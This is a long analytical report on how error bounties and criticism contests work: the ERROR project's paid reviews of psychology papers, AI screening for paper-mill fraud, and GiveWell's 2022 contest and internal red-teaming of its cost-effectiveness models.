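Another minor-error report concerned a 2019 paper on genetically modified food, where a few of the problems were probably typing errors. In *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, on a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction, the reviewer Florian Pargent found that the paper gave 38 predictors instead of 40, and 1.30% instead of 1.34% for another figure. He was more worried that the method could make predictions look better than they were. Joel et al. had also tested their models on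 a separate group of people, and the results of this stricter test supported the same conclusions. The recommender noted that without the second test, readers might have changed their minds about the paper.

The clearest change so far was to a paper's code. The analysis code for a 2014 paper by Cikara and colleagues did not run when the review began. The reviewer repaired it and reproduced the main results with small discrepancies. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* credits the reviewer and the author with giving the paper working, openly available code about a year later. The paper's conclusions stayed the same.

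*Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* gave the moderate grade to a paper on people's moods during the COVID-19 pandemic. The more statistical tests researchers run, the more results will look significant by chance, so they often apply a stricter standard when they run many. The paper's authors said they had done this, but they had done it only in the supplementary material. Under the stricter standard, 11 of the 42 significant results in the article were no longer significant. The authors had also treated repeated answers from the same person as coming from different people. They agreed that this was a mistake, and fixing it changed the significance of one more result. The main conclusions held after both changes.

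One major error in six reports is weak evidence about psychology as a whole. Even if ERROR had drawn the six papers at random, the true share with a major error could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64% (a 95% confidence interval). The project is also far behind schedule. In August 2024 Hussey expected to post three more reviews that September, bringing the total to four. Elson still counted four in July 2025. Reaching 100 by January 2028 would take more than three a month from that point.

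### A major error in a study of police killings

In 2018 Eric Hehman, Jessica Flake and Jimmy Calanchini published a study of where in the United States police disproportionately kill Black people. They compared regions using the Implicit Association Test, which uses how quickly people pair categories such as "Black" and "bad" as a sign of bias. One version measured racial prejudice and another measured the stereotype that links Black people with weapons. According to the abstract, only these implicit biases among White residents were associated with disproportionate killing of Black people after the study controlled for the main demographic differences.

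The reviewer, Will Lowe, found a problem with the paper's measure of disproportion, which was in essence the Black share of the people killed by police minus the Black share of the population. Subtracting the population share doesn't fully remove the effect of population, though it looks as if it should.

For example, suppose police everywhere kill Black residents at three times the rate of other residents. In a region where 5% of the population is Black, about 14% of the people killed will be Black, a difference of 9 percentage points. In a region where 20% of the population is Black, the figure is about 43%, a difference of 23 points. Black residents face the same relative risk in both regions, but the second region's score is more than twice as high. Any attitude that is more common among White people in regions with larger Black populations would then appear to predict killings, even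 if it had nothing to do with them.

In a reformulated model that handled population better, racial prejudice scores were no longer significantly related to police killings of Black people, but the weapons stereotype still was. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* therefore treated the error as affecting a core conclusion and recommended a correction, but made clear that half of the finding still held.

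Anyone can rerun both models, but unlike confirming a crash in curl, deciding that the second model is better takes statistical judgement. On Arslan's price list the fault would probably have earned €100 rather than €400, because it lay in the choice of model and not in the code. The two sides could have argued about it for years, but Hehman announced the verdict himself on social media in January 2025, and Lowe's fellow researchers praised him for it.

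It is unclear whether the journal has published a correction. The public record contains a detailed criticism and a gracious reply, which do not amount to a revision. Someone who reads the original abstract today may not know that half of its main claim is in doubt.

### Journals decide what gets corrected

Authors who accept an error report still have to persuade a journal to print a correction, and journals can be slow. Before he started his bounty, Arslan replied to a published critique of his work in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. The journal had sent him an outdated version of the critique, so his reply quoted three passages that the published version did not contain. Anyone could see the journal's mistake by comparing the two texts, but getting a short notice into print took from March to August and more than 40 emails.

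Editors can also accept a criticism and leave the paper uncorrected. *Error Report #3* (2025) describes apparent errors in a psychology meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) with 152 citations. The critic asked the journal's editor to investigate. The editor declined, but sent the criticism to peer reviewers, published it and did not dispute any of it. As of March 2025, the editor had still declined to correct or retract the meta-analysis.

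Medicine has had similar trouble with more serious consequences. ERROR (2025) posted on social media about a *BMJ* article on researchers who warned journals in 2019 of serious concerns about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, journals had retracted only 22. Another 135 were still unretracted and had been cited 1,989 times in evidence reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

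These delays affect whether error bounties are worth the money. Elson and colleagues want to compare the cost of running ERROR with the cost of leaving errors in place, including later grants for research that builds on a mistake. Elson told Nature that funders pay twice for an error, once for the faulty study and again by missing the chance to fund something better. Both costs continue if a reviewer finds the error but nobody who relies on the paper hears about it, so the savings depend on editors and funders as much as on the reviewers ERROR pays.

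### Why ERROR can't find enough reviewers

At first ERROR had too few willing authors. In April 2026 *Science* reported that ERROR could not find enough reviewers either, and was starting its own journal so that reviewers would earn publications for their work.

Low pay is the simplest explanation. In The Transmitter's interview, Wessel suggested that a junior researcher on $58,000 a year might check a paper for $1,000, and Poldrack agreed that strong enough financial incentives could work. On that salary, ERROR's top basic fee is about a week's pay and its minimum is little more than a day's. A reviewer who has to repair someone else's code could easily work longer than the fee covers. The bonus goes only to reviewers who find errors, and they can't know in advance whether they will.

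But pay is unlikely to be the whole problem. Scientists usually review journal papers without pay, although Poldrack pointed out that journals now struggle to find reviewers too. ERROR's basic fee also compares well with the few alternatives. The Unjournal, which pays researchers to evaluate studies publicly, was aiming for an average of $450 when someone from the project commented on Elson's letter.

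Hussey told Nature that reviewers may also need more technical knowledge than the authors, because they have to know which errors are likely. They must have no conflict of interest with the authors, which is difficult in a small field, where people who understand a method tend to know each other. Hussey began teaching a course on error detection at Bern in 2023, but each paper still needs a particular kind of specialist. Among the published reviews, Pargent had to understand a machine-learning method called random forests, Lowe had to see what was wrong with a regression, and Cikara's reviewer had to repair old code.

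Many people with the right skills are doctoral students or researchers on short contracts. They may later need a job or a reference from the people whose papers they criticise. ERROR tries to match reviewers with authors of similar standing, and Poldrack, a professor at Stanford, had little to fear from Wessel. Matching protects junior reviewers but makes suitable reviewers even harder to find.

Finally, error checking has done little for academic careers. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* notes that researchers have few incentives to review papers after publication. On the University of Bern's website, ERROR's organisers likewise call error detection unappealing because there is "little to gain and much to lose". They also think error detection needs money. Elson told Nature that "we cannot expect it to work for free", and he has asked two German research funders for support.

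The new journal shows that the organisers think a lack of academic credit is a large part of the problem. They are probably right about junior researchers, for whom a publication may be worth far more than a week's pay. Others have had a similar idea. *Introducing the Diamond Open-Access “Journal of Robustness Reports”* announced a journal for short reanalyses of published findings. But publishing criticism doesn't remove the career risk, and may increase it by making the criticism more prominent. Training more people in the right skills will also take years.

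If reviewers come forward at the same fees once the journal opens, lack of credit was probably the main obstacle. If they don't, ERROR could raise its fees for some papers and see whether those papers attract reviewers sooner. Google was able to make a similar comparison when it raised its rewards for some products but not others.

### A reward backed by law

In December 2025 an image sleuth, someone who searches scientific papers for duplicated or manipulated pictures, received a share of a settlement under the US False Claims Act. This law lets a private person, including someone who does not work for the institution, sue on the government's behalf over knowingly false claims made to obtain federal money, such as a research grant. If the case succeeds, that person usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

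ERROR welcomed the news but said it could not compete with "million-dollar bounties for whistleblowers". It pays a reviewer at most 3,500 francs, or roughly $4,000.

The law also avoids two of ERROR's main problems. A sleuth doesn't need the authors' consent to bring a case, and a court can order an institution to hand over documents and repay money. But the law covers only false claims made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A sleuth would earn nothing for finding an honest mistake like the one in the police study, however many people had relied on it. The reward also depends on how much public money is at stake, so a grave error in a cheap study is worth less than misconduct in an expensive one. And the sleuth may work for years on a case that fails.

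The two schemes therefore suit different problems. A large legal reward makes sense for suspected fraud, where authors have a strong reason to refuse an inspection. For ordinary errors it would probably do harm, because authors who feared a lawsuit would be even less likely to share their data.

### Checking papers with AI

ERROR's organisers hope that automation will eventually make error detection cheap enough to sustain. Scientists publish more than 10 million studies and other works a year, according to Zimmer (2026) in the *New York Times*, and no bounty could pay people to check more than a tiny fraction of them.

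The largest recent screening effort was a search for fraud. Adrian Barnett, an Australian researcher, and his colleagues trained a language model to recognise the writing of paper mills, companies that sell fake or worthless studies. They ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged more than 250,000. The flagged share rose from about 1% at the start of the century to more than 16% in 2022. In tests, the model recognised 91% of papers known to be fraudulent. Three journals already use it to screen submissions.

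A Czech news report, ČT24's *Výzkum analyzoval 2,6 milionu studií o rakovině, každá desátá byla podvodná*, says in its headline that one in ten of the papers was fraudulent. That is true only if the model rarely flags honest papers. Let f be the share of papers that are fraudulent and a the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest papers that the model flags by mistake. Then:

share flagged = 0.91f + a(1 − f)

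The model flagged about 9.6% of the papers. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, about 24,000 of the flagged papers, or one in ten, are honest. If the rate is 5%, about 123,000 are honest, nearly half of those flagged, and the true share of fraud among all the papers is closer to one in 20. Either rate is acceptable for a journal if an editor reads every flagged submission, but 5% would be far too high for someone publishing a list of suspects.

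A flag from this model means only that a paper's text resembles that of papers journals have already retracted. It doesn't identify a mistake that the authors could correct. Neither do the scores from the AI systems that hundreds of scientists built for SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Those systems were meant to predict whether a study would hold up if someone repeated it. A low score might help a funder decide which studies to repeat, but it would be useless as an entry in an error bounty because it gives the authors nothing specific to check.

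Volunteers at The Black Spatula Project look for specific errors in scientific papers. The project is named after a paper that led many people to throw away black plastic kitchen utensils and turned out to contain a simple arithmetic mistake. The volunteers give papers to different AI models with different instructions to see which combinations find errors and how serious those errors are.

They can test for missed errors using papers that authors have withdrawn because of known mistakes. False alarms are harder to measure, because someone has to check whether each newly reported error is real. For a difficult analysis, that takes the same rare expertise that ERROR already struggles to find. The experience of curl's maintainers suggests that if these tools spread before they become accurate, authors and editors could receive plausible reports faster than anyone could check them. A journal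 that needs five months to correct its own mistake would struggle to keep up.

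## GiveWell's contest for criticism of its estimates

Unlike ERROR, GiveWell can act on a criticism as soon as its researchers accept it. It publishes most of its spreadsheets and keeps a public changelog for its main models. Outsiders can therefore trace much of what happened to the criticisms from its 2022 contest, but usually can't tell whether they affected a grant.

### How GiveWell builds an estimate

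Most of GiveWell's models combine the size of a problem, the share of it that a programme prevents, and the programme's cost. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) includes a simplified example for bed nets in Uganda. Reaching a child under five costs about $22. The nets give two years of effective protection, malaria would otherwise kill 0.6% of young children each year, and nets prevent 51% of those deaths. Multiplying these three numbers gives about six deaths prevented for every 1,000 children reached.

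GiveWell then adds 15% to the result for deaths prevented among older people, 71% for the higher incomes that children may earn later if they avoid malaria, and 38% for other benefits and drawbacks. It subtracts 4% for possible problems at the charity and 33% because other funders may spend less on nets when the charity spends more. To add deaths and incomes together, it uses moral weights, which are numbers for how much one kind of benefit is worth compared with another. GiveWell estimates that the nets are 18 times as cost-effective as cash.

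Some of these inputs come from trials and surveys, while others are educated guesses. GiveWell thinks there is a 50% chance that the true figure for the Ugandan nets lies between 7 and 27 times cash, a range that includes the bar of 10 it used in 2022. Anyone can check the multiplication, but a critic who disputes the 71% for future incomes is mostly disputing a judgement.

GiveWell gives the estimate the most weight when deciding on grants, but its researchers also consider what experts think of a programme and whether the charity has a good record. They don't always quantify these factors.

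### The terms of the contest

The contest ran from 6 September to 31 October 2022. GiveWell directed entrants to six models, covering malaria drugs, bed nets, vitamin A, cash incentives for vaccination, deworming and water chlorination. It excluded proposals for new programmes, complaints only about presentation, and arguments based only on intuition. Isabel Arjmand, who announced the contest for GiveWell, said that staff could evaluate narrow critiques more easily and that these were more likely to affect upcoming grants.

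Some readers wanted a broader contest. One replied to Arjmand's announcement of the winners on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that the most worrying criticisms of GiveWell were more fundamental. Commenters then discussed whether donors should promote economic growth instead of health, and whether charities prop up bad governments. Another reader answered that a convincing case for a growth programme would take far more than $20,000 worth of work.

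GiveWell's rules named two of its staff as judges. One had overseen the models for its top charities and the other created and reviewed such models, so they were judging criticism of work for which they were partly responsible. The largest share of the marks, 30%, was for the likelihood that an entry would affect funding, which required the judges to predict GiveWell's own decisions. The importance of the issue and overall impression counted for 20% each, and clarity and accuracy for 15% each.

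The rules also barred entries that harmed GiveWell's "reputation or goodwill", which could exclude almost any serious criticism if read literally. GiveWell evidently applied the rule more loosely, because it gave a first prize to an essay called "GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem".

All 49 entries that met the criteria won a prize. Noah Haber received $20,000 for the essay on uncertainty. Another $20,000 went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for a critique of the water model, which GiveWell expected to change one estimate by very roughly 5% to 10%. Eight entries received $5,000 each, and the other 39 received $500 each. The prizes totaled $99,500, compared with the $60,000 GiveWell had planned.

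One researcher read every entry and logged 100 separate suggestions, noting whether GiveWell would do more work on each and how urgent that work was. So the prizes cost about $1,000 per suggestion, not counting staff time. When GiveWell announced the winners in December 2022, it was still deciding which suggestions to adopt.

### Do the benefits of deworming fade?

Critics who had not entered the contest prompted the clearest change to a GiveWell estimate in this period. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) looks for cost-effective ways to make people happier. In July 2022 its researchers McGuire, Dupret and Plant published *Deworming and decay*, which criticised GiveWell's model of programmes that give schoolchildren drugs against parasitic worms.

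Most of the estimated value of deworming comes from higher incomes in adulthood, and the evidence for that is mainly from one experiment in Kenya. Researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. GiveWell averaged the results, cut the average by 87% because it seemed implausibly large, and assumed the remaining benefit would stay the same for 40 years of working life.

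HLI noticed that the measured benefit had shrunk from one survey to the next. It calculated a decline of 12% a year, which would halve the benefit about every five and a half years. Adding that decline to the model cut the total benefit by 60% and left nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities less than 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

GiveWell's staff told HLI that they knew about the decline but left it out for two reasons. They thought deworming helped children learn, which would raise their earnings for life, and they considered the surveys too imprecise to overturn that belief. They had also already cut the benefit by 87%. McGuire and colleagues objected that a large general discount should not excuse a specific mistake found later.

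By mid-August, Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, had replied publicly. He agreed that GiveWell had given too little weight to the decline but argued that HLI had overstated the effect. HLI had kept GiveWell's starting value, which came from an average of the surveys, and let the benefit fall from there. But if the benefit falls over time, it must have been above that average in the early years, so the estimate should have started higher. HLI later accepted that this was reasonable. In February 2023, McGuire added a note to the original post saying that the cut would be 10% to 30%, instead of the 60% to 70% that HLI had presented.

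GiveWell had made the same prediction of 10% to 30% in December, and estimated that the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. The final figure was at the bottom of the range. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (2023), Cohen considered whether the surveys were three imprecise measurements of a constant benefit or whether the benefit had really fallen.

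For the second reading, Cohen discounted each survey separately. Before seeing the Kenyan data, GiveWell would have expected deworming to raise incomes by about 1%, and Cohen moved each survey's result most of the way towards that figure. The raw benefit fell by more than 70% over the ten years between the first and last surveys, but the discounted benefit fell only from 1.6% to 1.3%, or about 2% a year.

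The lifetime benefit came to 0.115 if the effect was constant and 0.093 if it declined, in units based on the logarithm of income. Cohen gave the two readings equal weight:

(0.115 + 0.093) / 2 = 0.104

That is about 10% less than 0.115. Giving full weight to the decline would have produced a cut of 19%, so the result depended heavily on the choice of weights, which Cohen called highly subjective. Ten other long-term studies of childhood conditions and programmes were little help, since three suggested that effects fall over time, two suggested that they rise, and five were mixed. HLI replied that further research would probably change this picture and asked whether GiveWell might offer a prize or bounty for it. Another survey of the Kenyan participants was already under way and may eventually settle part of the argument.

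GiveWell (2023) recorded the adjustment in its changelog on 3 April, said that it was responding to HLI's criticism, and reported that the change cut its deworming estimates by 10% to 12%. The evidence that HLI caused this revision is about as strong as such evidence can be. GiveWell made the change after HLI's criticism and credited HLI for it. It had deliberately assumed a constant benefit, so it was not about to drop the assumption anyway. The Kenyan results were already available when HLI wrote, so their release did not prompt the change.

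The contest deserves little of the credit, because HLI published its critique six weeks before the contest opened, and GiveWell had promised to work on the problem by the time it opened. GiveWell later gave HLI $20,000 because the critique had influenced its thinking and helped to inspire the contest, but HLI had done the work without any offer of a prize.

It is harder to say whether the lower estimate changed any grants, since neither Cohen nor the changelog names one that became smaller because of HLI. *Economic losers*, a review by Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues at the charity evaluator SoGive, gives GiveWell's estimate for deworming as 12 to 19 times cash. Taking 12% off the bottom of that range leaves 10.6, still above the bar of 10. A 30% cut would have lowered it to 8.4, and HLI's original figure of 60% would have put the whole range below 10. The dispute over the starting value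 therefore determined whether the criticism seriously threatened deworming grants or only modestly reduced the estimate. SoGive's own estimate was only 6 to 10 times cash, so GiveWell's could still be too high for other reasons.

### The August 2022 change to the top charity list

GiveWell also changed its list of top charities in August 2022, a few weeks after HLI's post. SoGive had counted four deworming charities among GiveWell's top charities. By September, GiveWell's contest page referred to "top charities and deworming programs" as separate groups. The timing alone does not show that HLI's criticism led GiveWell to remove the deworming charities from the list.

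This is possible given the dates, but there is no good evidence for it. GiveWell has credited HLI with the adjustment for decay and with helping to inspire the contest, but did not mention the list in either case. In August the two sides were also still arguing about how large the cut should be.

The change to the list makes HLI's influence harder to trace. Once deworming charities had lost their top status, a lower estimate could no longer remove them from the list. It could only affect individual grants, which GiveWell might reduce for many other reasons. GiveWell's December prediction that the list would probably stay the same did not cover deworming either, because those charities were already off the list.

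### Haber and the optimizer's curse

Haber's essay was about how GiveWell uses all its estimates. If two programmes are both really worth 10 times cash, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, each estimate will be either 14 or 6. At least one will be 14 in three cases out of four. A funder who picks the programme with the higher estimate will therefore see an average estimate of 12 (0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 6) for a programme worth only 10. Neither estimate is biased, but picking the higher one favours overestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

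It holds for any number of programmes whose estimates are right on average. Let a be the programme with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Write x for an estimate, θ for a true value and E for the average over many repetitions. Since a has the highest estimate, x_a can never be lower than x_b, so:

E(x_a) ≥ E(x_b) = θ_b ≥ E(θ_a)

On average, then, the estimate for the chosen programme is at least as high as its true value. If every estimate were equally uncertain, this would inflate the top estimates but would not distort the ranking much. Differences in reliability distort the ranking more, because less reliable estimates are more likely to land at the top by luck.

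The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such a programme before seeing the evidence. Suppose that the true values of programmes like these have mean m and standard deviation τ, that the error in an estimate x has standard deviation s, and that both follow a bell curve. Estimates vary partly because programmes really differ (variance τ²) and partly because of error (variance s²). The best guess moves from m towards x in proportion to the part that comes from real differences:

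best guess = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (x − m)

Here are two invented programmes, with a prior mean of 8 times cash and a standard deviation of 3.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 14 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 6 | 1.5 |
| Weight on the estimate | 9 / 45 = 0.2 | 9 / 11.25 = 0.8 |
| Best guess | 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 | 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 |
| 20th percentile without a prior | 9.0 | 10.7 |

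A looks better at first, but B is the better choice, and A falls below the bar of 10.

Haber recommended giving each important input a range of values and running the model many times with random draws from those ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. GiveWell could then rank programmes by a cautious result such as the 20th percentile, which four out of five runs exceed. B also ranks higher under this rule, as the last row of the table shows.

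Uncertainty can also affect the best guess itself. A reader of GiveWell's blog imagined a text-message reminder that does $2 of good and costs either 10 cents or $1. Dividing $2 by the average cost gives a ratio of 3.6, but averaging the two possible ratios, 20 and 2, gives 11. When Sam Nolan, Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao put a range on every input for an entry that won an honourable mention, however, GiveWell's average estimates hardly moved. The stronger argument for modelling uncertainty is therefore that it might change the ranking.

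### What GiveWell adopted and what it rejected

GiveWell answered in December 2023, more than a year after the contest closed. It promised to publish low and high values (the 25th and 75th percentiles) for important inputs and to run Monte Carlo simulations for its top charities. It had already added simpler checks to several reports, including those on vitamin A and clubfoot treatment. It said the contest had changed its position, and thanked Haber and four other entrants by name. This is a documented change to GiveWell's research methods, but it did not expect the change to redirect much money, because it would still rank programmes by its best guess.

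GiveWell refused to rank by the 20th percentile because it thought this would count the same doubts twice. Its researchers say they usually adjust a figure like A's 14 before putting it into a model. They reduce inputs they distrust, as with the 87% cut for deworming, so the published estimate should already be closer to 9.2.

Suppose that, after all such reductions, another invented programme, C, has a best guess of 11.5 with a standard deviation of 2.7, while B has a best guess of 11.2 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The 20th percentile is about 9.2 for C and 10.1 for B, so Haber's rule would choose B, although C should do slightly more good on average.

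GiveWell accepted that it could, in principle, remove its reductions and instead shrink the final result towards a prior, as the formula does. But its researchers find it easier to judge whether a rise in income is plausible than whether a whole programme could be 15 times as cost-effective as giving cash. They also worried that simple mistakes in individual inputs would be harder to spot if nobody expected those inputs to look sensible. Simulation wouldn't help if the model left out an important benefit, because the random draws only vary what is already in the model.

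This answers Haber well if the reductions are roughly the right size. GiveWell admitted that it could not prove they were, because nobody can observe the true value of most inputs. It also had not audited all of its assumptions, and its own review found two clear failures.

One error was in GiveWell's figures for rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The figures implied that the virus caused 36% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Nigerian state of Bauchi but only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar, a difference that GiveWell found implausible. Correcting the error would probably not change the overall estimates much, because the vaccination programmes also prevent other diseases.

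The other failure concerned mosquitoes that have become resistant to the insecticide on bed nets. Scientists measure resistance by exposing mosquitoes to the insecticide and counting how many die, and in many countries the share killed ranges from none to all, depending on the test. GiveWell had averaged the tests for each country. It reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, so, other things equal, a net in Chad counted for less than half as much as one in Nigeria. GiveWell concluded that it was probably measuring mostly noise and might have been directing money away from Chad.

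Isobel Phillips had won an honourable mention for arguing that better modelling of resistance could change the Against Malaria Foundation's cost per life saved by up to 20%. GiveWell promised to fix the problem but did not name Phillips among the entrants it thanked. Her entry may have prompted the fix, or GiveWell may have found the problem while checking Haber's argument.

Before GiveWell gave its full answer, Rao had argued for going further than Haber in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. Using a rough prior, Rao shrank the estimates for GiveWell's top charities much as the formula above does. New Incentives, which gives families in Nigeria cash for vaccinating infants, fell from second place to fourth. When Rao included only a quarter of the uncertainty, it fell to third, and with an eighth it stayed second. A simulation that covers only some of the inputs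 could therefore wrongly reassure GiveWell.

Simulations that include only some sources of uncertainty could also be unfair. A trial's margin of error is easy to include, while doubts about whether its results apply in another city are much harder to put into numbers. A charity whose evidence comes from small but highly relevant trials would then look more uncertain than one that relies on precise trials from somewhere quite different.

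However, Rao started from GiveWell's published estimates, which GiveWell had already reduced out of scepticism, so the objection about double counting applies to this ranking too. Rao also conceded that the bell curves were unrealistic, and later added a note withdrawing support for some of the arguments. The critics have shown that GiveWell's informal reductions sometimes fail, but not that a formal method would choose better programmes. GiveWell doubts that anyone will ever know whether it would.

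GiveWell was late with one of the changes it had promised. In 2024 a reader asked where it had published a simulated range for a programme's overall cost-effectiveness. GiveWell admitted that it had not added these ranges to its reports, because it had run into problems with the full analysis and had put other updates first. It promised again to add them for its top charities. The checks it had published by then changed one input at a time, which shows which inputs matter but not how uncertain the final estimate is. It is unclear whether GiveWell has since added the ranges.

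### Iron fortification and moral weights

GiveWell had also funded Fortify Health, a charity that adds iron to wheat flour in India. The value of this work depends on how many people have anaemia and how much of it comes from a lack of iron. In *Cost-effectiveness of iron fortification in India is lower*, which won $5,000, Akash Kulgod argued that both figures should be heavily revised based on recent research and a national nutrition survey, which made the programme look less cost-effective.

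When GiveWell announced the prize, it guessed that its view of iron fortification would not change much. Its detailed reply, *A response to a Change Our Mind Contest entry on iron fortification* (Martin, 2023), came almost exactly a year after the contest closed. In it, Martin thanked Kulgod for leading GiveWell to investigate questions it had not considered before. By then GiveWell had granted about $9.5 million to iron fortification programmes, and there is no sign that Kulgod's entry changed a grant.

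Any later change would be difficult to attribute to Kulgod, because a separate search for faults, described in GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking*, was part of the reason GiveWell began rewriting its reports on iron. In *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash*, Fortify Health's Senanayake (2026) writes that GiveWell made the charity an $8.2 million grant in 2021, projecting that it would be five times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and later estimated that it had been 12 times as cost-effective. Over three years the charity had grown from reaching fewer than half a million people to more than 20 million. This doesn't show that Kulgod was wrong about anaemia, because a programme can help each person less than expected and still beat its forecast if it reaches people cheaply enough.

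Two other honourable mentions went to essays on moral weights. In one, Trevor Woolley and Ethan Ligon argued that GiveWell undervalued transfers to the poor. Changing that value could affect the estimates for many programmes, because GiveWell measures everything against cash. If it decided that cash was worth 25% more, a programme that only saves lives would drop from 12 times as cost-effective as cash to 9.6 times.

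GiveWell doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to either essay. The EA Forum's page of posts about the contest, *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest*, lists GiveWell's later responses on iron and uncertainty but none on moral weights. The changelog records no change to moral weights between January and August 2023. Data on health and income don't show how much extra income is worth as much as a life, so GiveWell had no straightforward way to test these criticisms.

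The same forum page includes a post called *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is transformative AI). It lists no reply to that post either.

### What the changelog credits to critics

GiveWell recorded 43 numbered changes to its main models between January and August 2023. It mentioned outside criticism in only one, the deworming adjustment, and named no contest entrant in any of them.

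Several changes did concern subjects that entrants had raised. In June GiveWell revised its calculation of malaria deaths. Several entrants had pointed out a problem with this calculation, but GiveWell already knew about it when they did. It increased its assumption from 0.5 to 0.75 indirect deaths for every direct one, citing conversations with malaria experts. Together with other changes, this increased its estimates for bed nets by 4% to 27%. On the same day GiveWell replaced a rough guess about the medical costs that its programmes save. Entrants had questioned how it handled these costs for water programmes, but GiveWell attributed the change to its own new model.

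Samantha Field and Yannish Naik had won an honourable mention for a critique of the New Incentives model. In August GiveWell changed how that model handled existing vaccination rates, which lowered its estimates by between 13% and 91% in every Nigerian state it had already modelled except Sokoto. GiveWell attributed this to survey data and its own new method. It also made two changes to its figures for insecticide resistance because of new information about which nets the Against Malaria Foundation would buy. Neither change was related to Phillips's argument about noisy tests.

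Entrants may still have influenced some of this work, since GiveWell was using its list of 100 suggestions to set priorities. Outsiders can't confirm this without a record of what GiveWell did about each suggestion. The contest's effect on grants is just as unclear. Researchers may well have used some entries in the funding round that followed, but the January 2023 changelog has no record of it.

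Many of the changes GiveWell made on its own were larger than the one HLI prompted. When it split its deworming estimate for the Democratic Republic of Congo by province, a single figure of 1.0 times cash became a range from 0.3 to 21.4. Correcting a copy-and-paste error in the deworming model for one region of Cameroon cut that estimate by 40%. The error was easy to verify and its effect was well above the contest's 10% threshold, but GiveWell's own staff reported finding it.

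## What changed GiveWell's grants without a contest

In August 2023, four months before it fully answered Haber, GiveWell began another search for faults in its work, mostly using its own staff. It has since learned of other errors through household surveys and AI models. GiveWell offered no prizes for any of this, so these efforts are a useful comparison with the contest.

### Red teaming the top charities

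The 2023 search covered GiveWell's four top charities, which provide malaria drugs for children, bed nets, vitamin A supplements and cash payments for vaccination. They had received more than $1 billion on GiveWell's recommendation. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), about five researchers worked full time for two weeks on each charity. Most had little experience with these programmes and so had fewer settled opinions. Five to seven colleagues who knew the programmes better answered questions and assessed the arguments, and one to four outside experts per charity sent written comments.

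The core team spent about 40 working weeks on this, or roughly 1,600 hours, not counting the colleagues who helped. That is a little over 2% of the more than 70,000 hours GiveWell's researchers work each year.

The team found four mistakes that GiveWell thought it should have caught, and ten issues that it had known about but put off. GiveWell predicted that dealing with them would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to not make another $5 million to $40 million, out of about $325 million. When it published this forecast in September 2024, it had already adjusted some recent grants.

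GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) gives final figures of about $37 million added and $20 million prevented, out of about $340 million. GiveWell also scored its progress on each issue from 0 (none) to 10 (completely resolved). The first four rows below list the mistakes.

| Issue | Score | What GiveWell did | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
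| People who would get nets or other help elsewhere | 7 | Cut estimates for nets by 20–25% | Little work on supplying nets through clinics |
| Disease figures from a single source | 8 | Compared several sources, which moved most of the money | A threefold gap between sources on maternal deaths in Nigeria has not yet affected grants |
| Overlap between programmes | 7 | Cut the vitamin A estimate by about 15% where children also get an antibiotic | No full analysis across programmes |
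| Too little contact with outside experts | 8 | Spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 | The effect is hard to establish |
| Other ways to increase use of nets and vitamin A | 5 | Funded a study of net use, already under way | Little other work on the top charities |
| Effect on other funders | 5 | Commissioned a $197,000 outside review | Most other work, postponed after US aid cuts |
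| Whether nets, drugs and vaccines work as assumed | 7 | Updated its figures for how long nets last | No general update on insecticide resistance |
| Inconsistent assumptions | 8 | Made long-term income benefits more consistent | No systematic work on indirect deaths |
| Complicated models | 5 | Added short versions of 15–25 lines | The full models are still complicated |
| Factors missing from the models | 4 | Made a first attempt to count how vaccines protect unvaccinated people | No systematic work on other programmes |
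| What happens when cash for vaccination stops | 7 | Cut estimates for possible new states by 10–30% | Less work on other programmes |
| Odd monitoring and cost data | 7 | Got the vitamin A charity to improve its checks | No published reviews of past grants for nets or malaria drugs |
| Too few cross-checks on coverage and costs | 7 | Paid for independent surveys of water programmes | Other programmes need similar checks |
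| Doubts about vitamin A | 7 | Explored new trials and surveys | The uncertainty is about as large as before |

Checking disease figures against other sources accounted for about $34 million of the grants added and $14 million of those prevented. GiveWell had relied on estimates from the US-based Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). For Chad, the United Nations estimate of malaria deaths among young children was about 2.5 times as high as IHME's. GiveWell gave weight to both, which raised its own figure by about 70%. It then granted $25 million for nets and $3 million for malaria drugs, which it probably would not have done otherwise. GiveWell's noisy measure of insecticide resistance had also counted against Chad, so two separate problems may have been steering money away from the country. In the Nigerian state of Anambra, the correction lowered GiveWell's figure, and GiveWell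 decided not to renew a $20 million nets campaign.

Most of the other corrections changed an estimate but not the grants. GiveWell had assumed that only 5% to 10% of people would get nets without a campaign, because that was true in trials about 30 years earlier. It now thinks that 25% to 30% of young children would use nets from other sources. This lowered its estimate by 20% to 25%, at least twice the change sought in the contest, but did not affect any grant decision.

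GiveWell partly reversed one of its own earlier revisions. In June 2023 it had adopted a figure of 0.75 indirect deaths for every direct malaria death, but it later noticed that this implied malaria caused nearly all deaths in some Nigerian states. It now uses about 0.4 in Lagos.

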